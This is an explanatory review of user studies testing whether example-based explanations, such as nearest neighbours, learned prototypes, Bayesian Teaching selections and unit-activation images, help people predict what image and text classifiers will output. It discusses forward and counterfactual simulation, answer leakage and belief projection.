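# Do prototypes and similar examples help people predict what a model will do?

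## Simulation tests and the kinds of example shown in them

Example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing cases from its training data. A bank clerk who asks why a program refused a loan might see three earlier applicants who resemble the new one, whereas another method would list the features that counted most, such as income and debt. The approach is part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make opaque models, especially neural networks, understandable to the people who use them. Its advocates claim, among other things, that it helps people predict what a model will do. Microsoft advises designers of AI products to show examples similar to the user's input, partly on the grounds that users who understand the system's reasoning can then predict its behaviour. Whether they can do so has to be tested by experiment, and the results depend a good deal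 on what the experimenters ask and which examples they show.

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed 349 people the outputs of a small neural network that classifies pictures of single handwritten digits as 0 to 9. This kind of network is trained on MNIST, a standard collection of such pictures with their correct labels. The network is right about 99% of the time, but one of its errors is classifying a handwritten 6 as a 0.

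### Two ways to test prediction

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Simulatability is how well people can do this. The tests go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) asked researchers to measure interpretability instead of trusting themselves to recognise it.

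In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the handwritten 6 that the model misread as 0, the right response is 0, and a person who answers 6 is marked wrong. The score, called fidelity, is the share of a person's predictions that match the model's outputs.

In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the model's output for the original input. As Doshi-Velez and Kim framed it, the participant would see the 6, the output 0 and an explanation, and then say what would have to change in the picture for the model to output 6. They allowed for variants. In the one relevant here, Hase and Bansal edit the input themselves and ask what the model will output for the edited version, because predictions are easier to collect in quantity than inventive edits. A participant might see the same 6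 with its upper stroke lengthened and have to say whether the output is still 0. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines this task for question-answering models as predicting the model's answer to an altered input *x′*, given the original input *x*, the model's answer *y* and an explanation *e*.

Neither test measures an explanation's faithfulness, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as consistency with the model's decision process. A faithful explanation can still fail to improve a person's predictions.

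### Where the examples come from

The simplest kind is the nearest-neighbour example, a training case that lies closest to the input. Closeness here is usually not a matter of pixels. In its inner layers a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, a vector, and the space of these vectors is its latent space. Two 6s in different handwriting may share few pixels and still lie side by side there. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes the search, which for the digit classifier runs as follows:

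1. Pass every training picture through the trained network once and save its latent vector.
2. Pass the new picture through the same network to get its vector.
3. Measure the distance from that vector to each of the saved ones.
4. Show the pictures with the smallest distances, together with their labels. Ford and colleagues showed three.

The idea is older than today's networks. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) run the search at every layer. They credit the idea to Caruana and colleagues, who had suggested it for a network with a single layer.

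Which example the user sees can depend on how distance is measured. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) first multiply each number in the vector by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, so that differences with more effect on the output count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the misread 6 has the latent vector (3, 4) and that two training pictures, both classified as 0, have (4, 4) and (3, 6). Without weighting, the picture at (4, 4) is nearer, at a distance of 1 rather than 2. If the weights towards the class 0 are 3 and 0.5, the input moves to (9, 2) and the training pictures to (12, 2) and (9, 3). The distances become 3 and 1, so the user sees the other picture, although the network and the input are the same. Microsoft warns designers about similarity criteria that mean nothing to users, and distance in a latent space may be one.

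A prototype is a case that represents a class or a whole dataset, and it can be chosen without reference to a particular input. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes prototype selection, which looks for the smallest set of instances that can represent the data, from case-based explanation, which retrieves the cases that the network places nearest to a given query. Some models learn their prototypes as latent vectors and compare every input with them. Part-prototype networks do this with parts of images. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, scores each class by matching regions of the input to learned image patches. These networks use the comparison to compute their output, whereas a twin system looks up nearest neighbours after the network has produced its output.

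Examples can also be called normative or comparative, depending on their role for the user. A normative example comes from the class the user intended and shows what the model treats as typical of that class. A comparative example resembles the input but comes from another class, for contrast.

| Kind of example | Rule for choosing it | What a user might see for the 6 classified as 0 |
|---|---|---|
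| Nearest neighbour | Smallest distance to the input, usually in latent space | Training 0s that look like this 6 |
| Prototype | Represents a class | A typical 0 |
| Part-prototype | Learned patch that matches a region of the input | A closed loop from a training 0 |
| Normative example | Comes from the intended class | Ordinary 6s |
| Comparative example | Resembles the input, comes from another class | A 0 that looks like this 6 |

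The rows overlap. The same training 0 could serve as a nearest neighbour or a comparative example, since 0 is the other class for the person who wrote the 6. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Papernot and McDaniel call their retrieved neighbours prototypes, and Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, measure similarity on the input itself and classify comparative examples as counterfactual ones. A result about "prototypes" in one paper may therefore concern what other researchers would call neighbours.

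### Why people might learn well from examples

The expectation that examples would suit people comes from both AI and psychology. In case-based reasoning, a branch of AI, a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. Researchers in this field have long argued that cases make intuitive explanations. Psychologists have proposed that people classify a new thing by comparing it either with instances they remember (exemplar theories) or with a summary of what is typical of the category (prototype theories). Under either theory, a training case seems similar to what people already use to classify things. Chen and colleagues appeal to the same intuition when they compare their network to ornithologists and physicians, who justify a classification by pointing to characteristic parts.

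All of this concerns how people sort things. Three training pictures may not reveal how a network sorts them, because the features that make two pictures look alike to a person may not be the ones that place them close together in latent space. The argument is a hypothesis, and for a long time hardly anyone tested it. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found adequate user testing in about 1% of papers on explanation in case-based reasoning.

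### Four outcomes that come apart

A user study of examples may record whether people predict the model's output, detect its errors or accept its output, or how they rate the explanation. Studies often measure acceptance and error detection with the same question, "Is this output correct?", and differ only in how they score the answers. If half the outputs are wrong, a participant who always answers yes accepts 100% of them and judges 50% of them correctly.

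Predicting a model's output is a different skill from spotting its errors. Suppose a participant correctly reads an ambiguous digit as a 6, but the model outputs 0. If asked to predict the output, she answers 6 and is wrong. This is belief projection, which means predicting that the model will give the answer one would give oneself. If she is told that the output was 0, the same reading lets her spot the error at once. Another participant may have noticed that the model tends to take 6s with a short upper stroke for 0s, so he correctly predicts 0. But having seen several training 0s of the same shape, he may decide that 0 is a fair reading and let the error pass.

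Ford and colleagues measured something close to that last step. Their participants rated how correct each classification was on a five-point scale, some with the three nearest neighbours in view and some without. In an experiment with 165 people, the average rating for misclassified digits was 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without them. Both groups still rated the wrong outputs as incorrect on average, but people who saw neighbours rated them as slightly more correct, which is the opposite of what we would expect if examples exposed errors. The neighbours had no reliable effect on trust in the system or satisfaction with it. Participants did not have to predict any outputs, so the study does not show whether neighbours help people do that.

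People's ratings of explanations can also fail to match their performance. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed Kannada digits to 98 people with no background in the script. Each digit came with the model's classification and three training cases from the predicted class. When the training cases were more typical of that class, participants judged the classification correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary nearest neighbours. But they did not rate these explanations as more helpful, and they reported no more trust or satisfaction. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation predicted their accuracy in counterfactual simulation. A study that reports only ratings therefore doesn't show whether examples help people predict what a model will do.

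### What a sound test has to control

A participant can do well in a simulation test for reasons unrelated to the explanation, most obviously because she knows the right answer. Suppose a weaker version of the digit classifier is right on 90% of pictures, and the test uses 100 pictures drawn at random. A participant who always gives the true label will typically match the model on about 90 of them, a fidelity of about 90%, without having learned anything about the model. If the experimenters instead pick 50 pictures that the model classifies correctly and 50 that it misclassifies, the same strategy gives her a fidelity of 50%.

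The general relation is simple. Let *a* be the share of test items on which the model is right, *p* the share of those items that the participant predicts, and *q* the share of the model's errors for which she names the exact wrong output. Then

fidelity = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*.

A participant who always gives the true label has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so their fidelity equals *a*. On balanced items, where the model is right half the time, a participant must predict some of the model's errors to score above 50%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a participant who scores 0.7 on such items must match at least 40% of the model's mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

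Balance alone is not enough. Poché and colleagues used language models in place of human participants. In one condition, these simulators saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no outputs or explanations, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is probably because the same texts confused the simulator and the model under test in the same way. People may also share a model's mistakes, so a high score with an explanation is little evidence that the explanation helped unless the score without it is known.

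Simulation tests need a baseline in which participants work on the same cases without explanations. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the predictor first answers with only the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, then receives the explanation and answers again. The gain between the two rounds is the effect of the explanation. Hase and Bansal add that participants should have to answer every item. Otherwise, a method whose explanations cover only a few inputs looks better than it is, because people skip the rest. In their counterfactual test, half of the edits change the model's output and half don't. Otherwise, participants could score well by repeating the original output.

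Choosing a baseline takes more care when the explanation consists of examples, because examples are also extra data. If one group sees three labelled neighbours beside each input and another sees an empty space, the first group gets more data as well as an explanation. Ford and colleagues filled the space with three unrelated digits and their labels, which is a fairer comparison than leaving it blank.

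### When the explanation contains the answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward test shows the participant the explanation alongside the input whose output she has to predict. This is a serious flaw when the explanation consists of nearest neighbours, because she can read the output off their labels (answer leakage). For example, a participant who sees the unclear 6 beside three training pictures labelled 0 can answer 0 and be marked correct without understanding anything about the model. The leakage is nearly total with the weighted search of Keane and colleagues, which tends to return neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the input, and Ford and Keane restrict their search to that class. A high score under these conditions would also have little practical use, because finding neighbours in latent space requires running the network on the input, so anyone who can show the neighbours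 could show the output instead.

Removing the labels is of limited help, because people can still recognize most pictures of a 0. Poché and colleagues found the same problem with text. They replaced the class names with neutral ones such as "Class_0", then tested an explanation that deliberately gave only the original class name, for instance "surgeon". It outscored all the other concept-based explanations, although it held no information about how the model behaves. The simulators were again language models, but a human reader could also use the name to work out the answer. Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline of this sort, so that a method is credited with explaining the model only if it scores higher than an explanation that just leaks the class name.

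The usual remedy is to test participants on different items from the ones explained to them. *ConSim* (2025) describes a test that begins with an introduction to the task. In the learning phase, participants see inputs with the model's outputs, sometimes with explanations, and in the evaluation phase they see new inputs without either. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing. Separating the items makes the test harder with example-based methods, because each explanation applies to a single input. Participants have to generalise from the neighbours of other pictures without seeing any neighbours of the one they are judging. Counterfactual simulation avoids much of this difficulty. The participant sees neighbours of the original 6, whose output she already knows, so their three labels of 0 only repeat what is on the screen. She still has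 to work out whether a longer upper stroke will change the output to a 6.

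## How the choice of training examples changes what people predict

A nearest-neighbour search selects examples by their distance from the input, regardless of what people conclude from them. To help people predict the model, it seems more sensible to select the examples most likely to lead them to its output. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with 631 online participants. Examples chosen this way helped people predict the model's correct outputs but made no clear difference to how often they predicted its errors.

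### Choosing examples for a simulated learner

Bayesian Teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. The teacher is a program that has the model's output for an image and looks for a few training examples from which a learner would infer that output. It cannot try out thousands of sets on a real person, so a second program, the simulated learner, takes the person's place. The rule for choosing examples is

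P_T(examples | y*, d*) ∝ f_L(y* | d*, examples).

Here d* is the target image and y* is the label the model gave it, which the person has to predict. The simulated learner is f_L, and the right-hand side is the probability that it gives d* the label y* after seeing the examples. P_T is the probability that the teacher chooses a given set of examples. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so if one set is three times as likely as another to lead the learner to the model's label, the teacher is three times as likely to choose it.

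Yang and colleagues illustrate the task with a picture of a barn that the model classifies as a flagpole. The participant sees this picture beside two training pictures of barns and two of flagpoles, and has to say whether the model chose "barn" or "flagpole". The simulated learner scores a set of four training pictures by working out how well the target image fits each pair, then dividing the fit with the flagpoles by the sum of both fits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fit is 0.09 with the flagpoles and 0.01 with the barns. The score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, so these four pictures would probably lead the learner to the model's output. Another set, with a fit of 0.03 to the flagpoles and 0.07 to the barns, scores 0.3 and would probably lead the learner to answer "barn". If these were the only two sets available, the teacher would choose the higher-scoring one with a probability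 of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

In the experiment, the researchers used the scores directly. For each target image, they typically had about a million combinations of example pairs to choose from, and they counted a set as helpful if it scored above 0.8.

Every set contains two pictures from each category, so the labels don't reveal the model's output as they can with nearest neighbours. The pictures can still leak the answer to a lesser degree, because the program needs the model's output to choose them. A participant who notices that the target looks more like the flagpoles than the barns can answer "flagpole" for that reason alone.

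The simulated learner is also less like a person than its name suggests. It has the same internal parameters as the classifier whose outputs people must predict, and differs mainly in that it chooses between two categories using four examples. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by noting that the classifier learned from human labels. They also found that participants without explanations did better on the categories that the classifier handles well. But the classifier may still measure similarity differently from people, probably especially where it makes mistakes.

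### When people expect the model to agree with them

The classifier was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, trained on the photographs of ImageNet. Yang and colleagues took 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including some the classifier handled very well, some it handled very badly and others it tended to confuse with these. Each participant then predicted the classifier's output for 150 images, 50 that it had labeled correctly and 100 that it had labeled wrongly. They chose between two labels, one of which was always the true one. The other was the classifier's own label if it had been wrong, or a category it easily confuses with the true one if it had been right. Participants knew that the "robot" sometimes made mistakes, but they never learned whether their own predictions were right.

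This mix of items heavily penalises belief projection. The model is right on 50 of the 150 items, so a participant who recognises every image and assumes that the model does too would have a fidelity of about 33%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The experiment had 15 conditions. Participants saw the real category names with no examples, helpful examples or "random" examples, or they saw the names "Category A" and "Category B" with helpful or random examples. The researchers left out neutral names without examples, which would have left participants guessing. Each of the five arrangements came with no saliency map or with one of two styles of map. The maps marked the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, either by colouring the image or by blurring everything else.

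The main comparison is between 76 people who saw only the target image and the category names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. The table shows their results alongside those of three imaginary participants.

| Participant | Correct outputs predicted | Errors predicted | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives the true label | 100% | 0% | 33% |
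| Predicts the model perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group without explanations | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |
| Group with helpful examples and maps | 78.90% | 43.98% | 55.04% |

Participants who saw no explanations seem to have mostly expected the model to be right, rather than guessing. They predicted most of its correct outputs but missed two-thirds of its errors, and their fidelity was about what guessing would produce. Familiarity with the categories also mattered. Seven raters judged whether they could match the images in each trial to their labels. The more familiar a pair of categories was, the better participants predicted the model's correct outputs and the worse they predicted its errors. People were most likely to assume that the model would get an image right when they found the image easy themselves.

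The explanations raised fidelity by about five percentage points, but the gain depends on the proportion of errors in the test. People who saw the explanations correctly predicted 11.4 points more of the model's errors and 6.4 points fewer of its correct outputs, and the test had twice as many errors as correct outputs. If the model were right on 90% of items and people predicted correct and wrong outputs at the same rates as here, the group without explanations would score about 80% (0.9 × 85.26 + 0.1 × 32.54), and the group with explanations would score about 75%. At these rates, the explanations stop helping once the model is right more than about 64% of the time. People might well behave differently with a more accurate model, but the result does not show that these explanations would improve predictions of a classifier that is usually right.

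### Separating the examples from the maps

The main comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training examples, because the same people also saw saliency maps. Yang and colleagues count both as Bayesian Teaching, since the method can treat individual pixels as small examples, but a map is the kind of feature-based explanation that example-based methods are supposed to replace. Another 35 people saw real category names and helpful examples without maps, but the paper does not compare their fidelity with the control group's. Instead, it estimates the effects of examples and maps from all the conditions together.

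In that analysis, the maps account for the pattern in the table. They made people more likely to predict the model's errors and less likely to predict its correct outputs. Pooled helpful and random examples had no reliable effect on either (*p* = 0.49 for errors and 0.11 for correct outputs).

Yang and colleagues think that maps help because they reveal when the classifier is relying on the wrong part of a picture. In the barn picture, the map gives more weight to the weathervane than to the building, which suggests a mistake. But answer leakage could again explain the benefit. The program computes the target's map for the label that the model chose, so on this trial the map highlights whatever supports "flagpole". A participant choosing between a barn and a flagpole can name the one that the highlighted part resembles. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants did this or understood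 how the model works.

Among the 419 people who saw examples, those given helpful sets were better at predicting the model's correct outputs than those given random sets. In the statistical analysis, helpful sets multiplied the odds of a right prediction by about 2.2. Someone who would predict 80% of the correct outputs with random examples would therefore predict about 90% with helpful ones. For the model's errors, the difference was close to zero and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

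The researchers spread the "random" sets evenly over the whole range of scores instead of drawing them at random from the training data, so about a fifth scored below 0.2 and pointed the simulated learner firmly to the wrong answer. Helpful examples were easier to distinguish from this mixture, which included misleading ones, than they would have been from a typical selection.

Because the random sets cover the whole range of scores, they also show how people do with examples that the method rates as unhelpful. Participants' fidelity fell with the score when the model was right, but the score made no difference when the model was wrong (*p* = 0.89). Yang and colleagues conclude that the method can predict which explanations will impair people's judgements. On correct outputs, low-scoring examples were worse than high-scoring ones, but it is less clear whether they were worse than no examples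 at all, because the researchers did not compare the two directly. It seems likely that they were, because examples as a whole had no effect on fidelity for correct outputs, so if the helpful sets raised it, the others probably lowered it.

When the model is right, its output matches the true label, so a participant can predict the output just by getting better at recognising the category. This may explain why helpful examples work only on those items. Yang and colleagues give the example of Yorkshire and silky terriers. Someone who can't tell these breeds apart can learn the difference from two good pictures of each, and will then agree with the model more often when it is right. The familiarity scores support this account, and suggest that pictures of unfamiliar categories taught people about the categories rather than about the classifier. On correct outputs, examples improved predictions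 for unfamiliar categories and worsened them for familiar ones, and on errors the pattern was reversed.

It is harder to see how someone could learn from four pictures to expect an error. The pictures would have to make a barn look like a flagpole to a person who can plainly see a barn. The simulated learner can predict the error because it shares the classifier's latent space, where the target image lies close to the flagpoles, but a person compares the pictures by eye.

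Yang and colleagues also asked 74 other people which of two pairs of examples had influenced the classification more. Participants picked the helpful pair over a random one 53% of the time and over an unhelpful one 64%. So people can to some extent recognise the examples that the method rates highly, but this tested their preferences, and they did not have to predict an output.

### Radiologists predicting an X-ray classifier

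Members of the same group later tried the method on chest X-rays. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a study with seven radiology residents and one medical student. The classifier checks for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

Each participant predicted the classifier's diagnosis for eight X-rays, four of which it had diagnosed correctly. For each one, they first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw four training X-rays: a correct and an incorrect finding of pneumothorax, and a correct and an incorrect all-clear. Each came with the true diagnosis, the classifier's output and a saliency map. Finally, participants saw the saliency map for the target X-ray and predicted the classifier's diagnosis. They got six out of eight right on average, and nobody got fewer than five.

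Participants who guessed would score four on average, as would participants who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and always assumed the classifier agreed with them. But the actual participants were far from perfect at diagnosis, so they may have shared some of the classifier's mistakes. Folke and colleagues checked for this by including each participant's own diagnosis in their statistical analysis. The classifier's output still helped to account for the predictions, so participants were not simply repeating their own diagnoses.

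That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the examples helped, because nobody made predictions without explanations as a baseline. The target's map is also an even bigger problem than in the earlier experiment. This classifier estimates the probability of pneumothorax at every pixel and bases its diagnosis on the pixels that score highest. The map displays those probabilities, so a radiologist who sees a bright patch can predict a positive diagnosis without looking at any of the four examples.

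In two further rounds, participants saw the classifier's diagnosis and decided whether to certify it for similar images. One round showed examples and maps, and the other showed only a map of the target. Participants certified correct diagnoses more often than wrong ones, but adding the examples made no reliable difference. These rounds tested error detection and acceptance rather than prediction, and with eight participants they could have missed a modest effect.

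### Earlier tests with selected prototypes

Bayesian Teaching selects examples for one image at a time, while some earlier methods selected a few cases to represent a whole group. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) introduced a model that sorts data into clusters and picks one real case as the prototype of each, along with the features that matter most in that cluster. Given a collection of recipes, for example, it might represent a chili cluster by a single chili recipe and mark beer, chili powder and tomato as the important ingredients.

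The researchers tested the prototypes on 24 people. Each person saw the ingredients of 16 recipes, one unnamed recipe at a time, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half of the recipes, people saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. For the other half, they saw each cluster's top ingredients from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that describes a cluster by how often each feature occurs in it. The lists were equally long, and the researchers left out the marks for important ingredients, so the comparison was between a real recipe and a list of typical ingredients. People assigned 85.9% of the recipes correctly with prototypes and 71.3% with typical ingredients. They took about the same time with both and preferred neither, so they seem not to have noticed that they did better with prototypes.

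This is a sizeable difference for a small test, and it is more convincing because the same people used both kinds of description. But the task doesn't show whether people were predicting the model or just sorting recipes sensibly. Two people, one of them Kim herself, decided the right cluster for each recipe, and their answers always matched the models' output. With no errors to predict, a participant who knows what goes into a chili could get full marks without knowing anything about the model. Kim and colleagues showed that a real recipe conveys a category better than a list of the category's common ingredients. They did not test whether people could predict the model when it was wrong, which is where belief projection fails.

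Kim, Khanna and Koyejo followed in 2016 with MMD-critic, a method that adds atypical cases to the prototypes. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that it chooses prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset as closely as possible, and "criticisms" from the parts that the prototypes represent poorly. With handwritten digits, the prototypes might be ordinary 6s, and a criticism might be a 6 with hardly any upper stroke. The human test measured how accurately and quickly people predicted the model's predictions. Later results on belief projection make criticisms appealing, because unusual cases may be the ones where people and a model disagree. To test whether criticisms help in those cases, an experiment would have to score the model's errors separately, as Yang and colleagues did.

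### Predicting a single unit inside a network

People do much better when they have to predict how a small part of a network will behave. A unit in an image classifier responds to some pattern, such as stripes or a dog's face, and its activation is a number that rises when the pattern is present. Researchers often try to work out what that pattern is by looking at the pictures that activate the unit most. These pictures are training-set examples of a kind, although they explain one unit rather than the whole model's output.

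Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether example photographs let people predict the activation of a unit in a neural network. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In an experiment with ten people, participants were right 92% of the time. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, which a computer generates to activate the unit as much as possible. Without any reference pictures, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

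Photographs had the advantage again in a second experiment with 23 people, in which experts on neural networks did no better than others. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with the full set of 18. Performance also improved when people saw the least activating pictures as well as the most activating ones, which is consistent with the idea behind criticisms, that people can learn from cases that don't fit.

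This success is partly because people have hardly any expectations about what a single unit in a model will do, so almost everything they know about it comes from the examples. When they predict a whole model's output, such as whether it will label a picture as a barn, they already have their own answer and may expect the model to give the same one. Examples then have to overcome those strong expectations.

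Borowski and colleagues also made the task as easy as they could by taking the new photographs from the two extremes of the unit's activation range. They warn that people may do less well with pictures that produce less extreme activations, and two follow-up studies support this.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy activated the unit more. This resembles counterfactual simulation, except that people predict the effect of a change on a unit and not on the model's output. They were right 60% of the time with no reference pictures and about 66% to 68% with photographs, synthetic images or a mixture as references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object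 was less covered would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants. The references added six to eight points to accuracy, compared with about 40 points for the same kind of examples in the easier task.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the original task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for every network. Larger networks and networks trained on more data were no easier to predict, and GoogLeNet, the oldest, was at least as easy to predict as the newest. Accuracy dropped sharply when the new pictures activated the unit less extremely.

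Even a high score on such a task would not mean that a person could predict the whole model's output. A classifier's output depends on many units, most of which will be in the middle of their range for an ordinary picture. If a person judged each of ten units correctly 92% of the time, and her mistakes were independent, she would get all ten right only about 43% of the time. She would also need to know how the network combines the units, and the pictures that activate a unit don't show this. A unit that responds to dogs' faces may strongly affect the output for one picture and be outweighed by other units for the next. Participants in these studies never had to predict the label the network would give an image.

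## Learned prototypes and predictions about altered inputs

Example photographs can help people predict how a single unit will behave, but users want to know what the whole model will output. In 2020, Hase and Bansal asked people to predict the outputs of classifiers that compare each input with learned prototypes, both for new inputs (forward simulation) and for edited ones (counterfactual simulation). As far as they knew, nobody had measured counterfactual simulation for a machine-learning model before. Prototype explanations improved people's predictions by almost ten percentage points for edited inputs but did not improve them for new ones. Few people took part, and the gain only just reached statistical significance.

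### How the classifier uses its prototypes

Hase and Bansal built one classifier for text and one for tabular data. The first sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The second uses details such as a person's education and occupation to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year.

In each classifier, a neural network *g* turns the input *x* into a latent vector *g*(*x*). The model also stores prototypes for each class *c* as vectors in the same latent space, 40 per class for the reviews and 20 per class for the income records. If P_c is the set of prototypes for class *c*, the score of that class is

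f(x)_c = max over p in P_c of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²).

The term ‖g(x) − p‖² is the squared distance between the input and a prototype. The exponential turns it into a Gaussian similarity, which equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula uses only the largest similarity for each class, so the model outputs the class of the prototype closest to the input. The part-prototype network of Chen and colleagues combines the similarities of many prototypes, but Hase and Bansal kept only the largest so that their explanations would be short.

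In this invented example, the latent space has two dimensions and each class has one prototype, at (1.5, 1) for positive reviews and (0, 1.5) for negative ones. The table shows one review going through two changes.

| Version of the review | Latent vector | Squared distance to the positive and negative prototypes | Positive score | Negative score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.29 | Positive |
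| Without the word "funny" | (0.7, 1) | 0.64 and 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 | Positive |
| With several words replaced | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.25 and 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.78 | Negative |

The output changes when the review ends up closer to the negative prototype than to the positive one. To predict this, a person needs some idea of both distances.

Training starts by clustering the latent vectors of all the training cases and using the clusters to place the first prototypes. It then adjusts the network, partly to keep inputs away from the other class's prototypes. In their conference slides, Hase and Bansal describe each final prototype as the latent vector of one training case, so they can show people that case. The prototype classifiers were almost as accurate as ordinary networks with the same early layers, scoring 80.6% against 80.9% on reviews and 81.9% against 83.5% on income.

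The appendix describes a more complicated calculation than the formula, with a final layer in which each prototype initially counts fully towards its own class and half as much against the other. Training can change these weights. If the finished model uses them, its output depends on more than the closest prototype, so an explanation that shows only that prototype leaves out part of the calculation.

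### What the explanation contained

A participant in the Prototype condition saw the score of the predicted class, the closest prototype and up to six importance scores. Each importance score measures how much one feature contributes to the input's similarity to that prototype. In the example above, removing "funny" lowers the similarity from 0.78 to 0.53, so the word has an importance of 0.25.

The program can't simply delete a value from an income record, because everyone has some level of education, for example. Instead, it compares the score for the real value with the average score over the values the person might plausibly have, given the rest of the record. Hase and Bansal left out any importance score below a small threshold, which left some explanations with no scores.

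Hase's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models* (2024), reproduces one such explanation. The input is the sentence "Despite modest aspirations its occasional charms are not to be dismissed." Its closest prototype is "Routine and rather silly", with a similarity of 9.96 out of 10, and the explanation lists no important words. If the display multiplies the formula's similarity by ten, the squared distance between the two sentences is about 0.004. The model represents them as almost the same point, although most readers would say that one recommends a film and the other dismisses it. The participant learns that the model treats the sentences alike but doesn't learn why.

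### Predictions before and after the explanations

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and trained them in the method and the task. They excluded two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing extremely quickly. Ten people took the test again with a different dataset and explanation method, for a total of 39 user tests and 2,166 responses.

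Each test covered one dataset and one of five methods. The methods were prototypes; LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the output; Anchor, which finds a rule under which the output is very likely to stay the same; Decision Boundary, which shows edits that would change the output; and Composite, which combines the other four.

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants read 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
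2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The baseline therefore already includes 16 ordinary examples of the model's behaviour. This test measures what prototypes add to those examples, and cannot show whether people would do worse without any examples.

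In the counterfactual test, participants also made predictions in two rounds, first without explanations and then with them. They saw the true label and the model's output for each original input. A program edited the reviews by replacing up to about five words with words that have similar word vectors, and edited the income records by changing one to three details to random values. It generated 10,000 versions of each input and picked one at random from those with the required output, so that half of the edits changed the model's output.

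Participants knew that the inputs were split equally among true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, so they had little reason to assume that the model agreed with them. In the counterfactual test, they also saw the true labels, so they could tell where the model had gone wrong.

### A gain on edited inputs

The table gives the results for the Prototype condition. The starting accuracy is the average across all five methods. The top two rows and the bottom two rows split the same 415 responses in different ways.

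| Responses included | Number | Accuracy before explanations | Change in points, with 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test, both datasets | 192 | 63.13% | +9.53 ± 8.55 | .032 |
| Forward test, both datasets | 223 | 69.71% | −2.64 ± 9.59 | .566 |
| Film reviews, both tests | 223 | 62.67% | +3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 |
| Income records, both tests | 192 | 70.74% | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 |

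Only the counterfactual gain was statistically significant. Adding it to the average starting accuracy of about 63% gives about 73%. No other method had a significant effect on either test when Hase and Bansal pooled the datasets, although LIME improved predictions about income when they pooled the tests.

The significant result combines reviews with income records, so it does not show that prototypes help people predict text classifiers. Hase and Bansal write that the prototypes did reliably well on edited inputs in both domains, but they do not report the counterfactual gain for each dataset in their results or appendix, and it cannot be calculated from the figures in the table. With equal numbers of responses, a gain of 19 points on income records and none on reviews would produce the same average as a gain of 9.5 on each. They have published their code and data, so someone could presumably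 calculate the split. Until then, the only figure for reviews is the gain of 3.68 points across both tests, which could easily be due to chance. Even with that gain, participants would still mispredict about a third of the outputs.

### How much weight the gain can bear

Six people answering 32 items each would produce the 192 counterfactual responses, and a gain of 9.53 points amounts to about 18 more correct answers. The interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, so the real benefit could be negligible or substantial. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their intervals are so wide. They also checked whether groups had improved merely because they had started unusually badly. The groups with the largest gains had started above average, except for one that started about a point below it.

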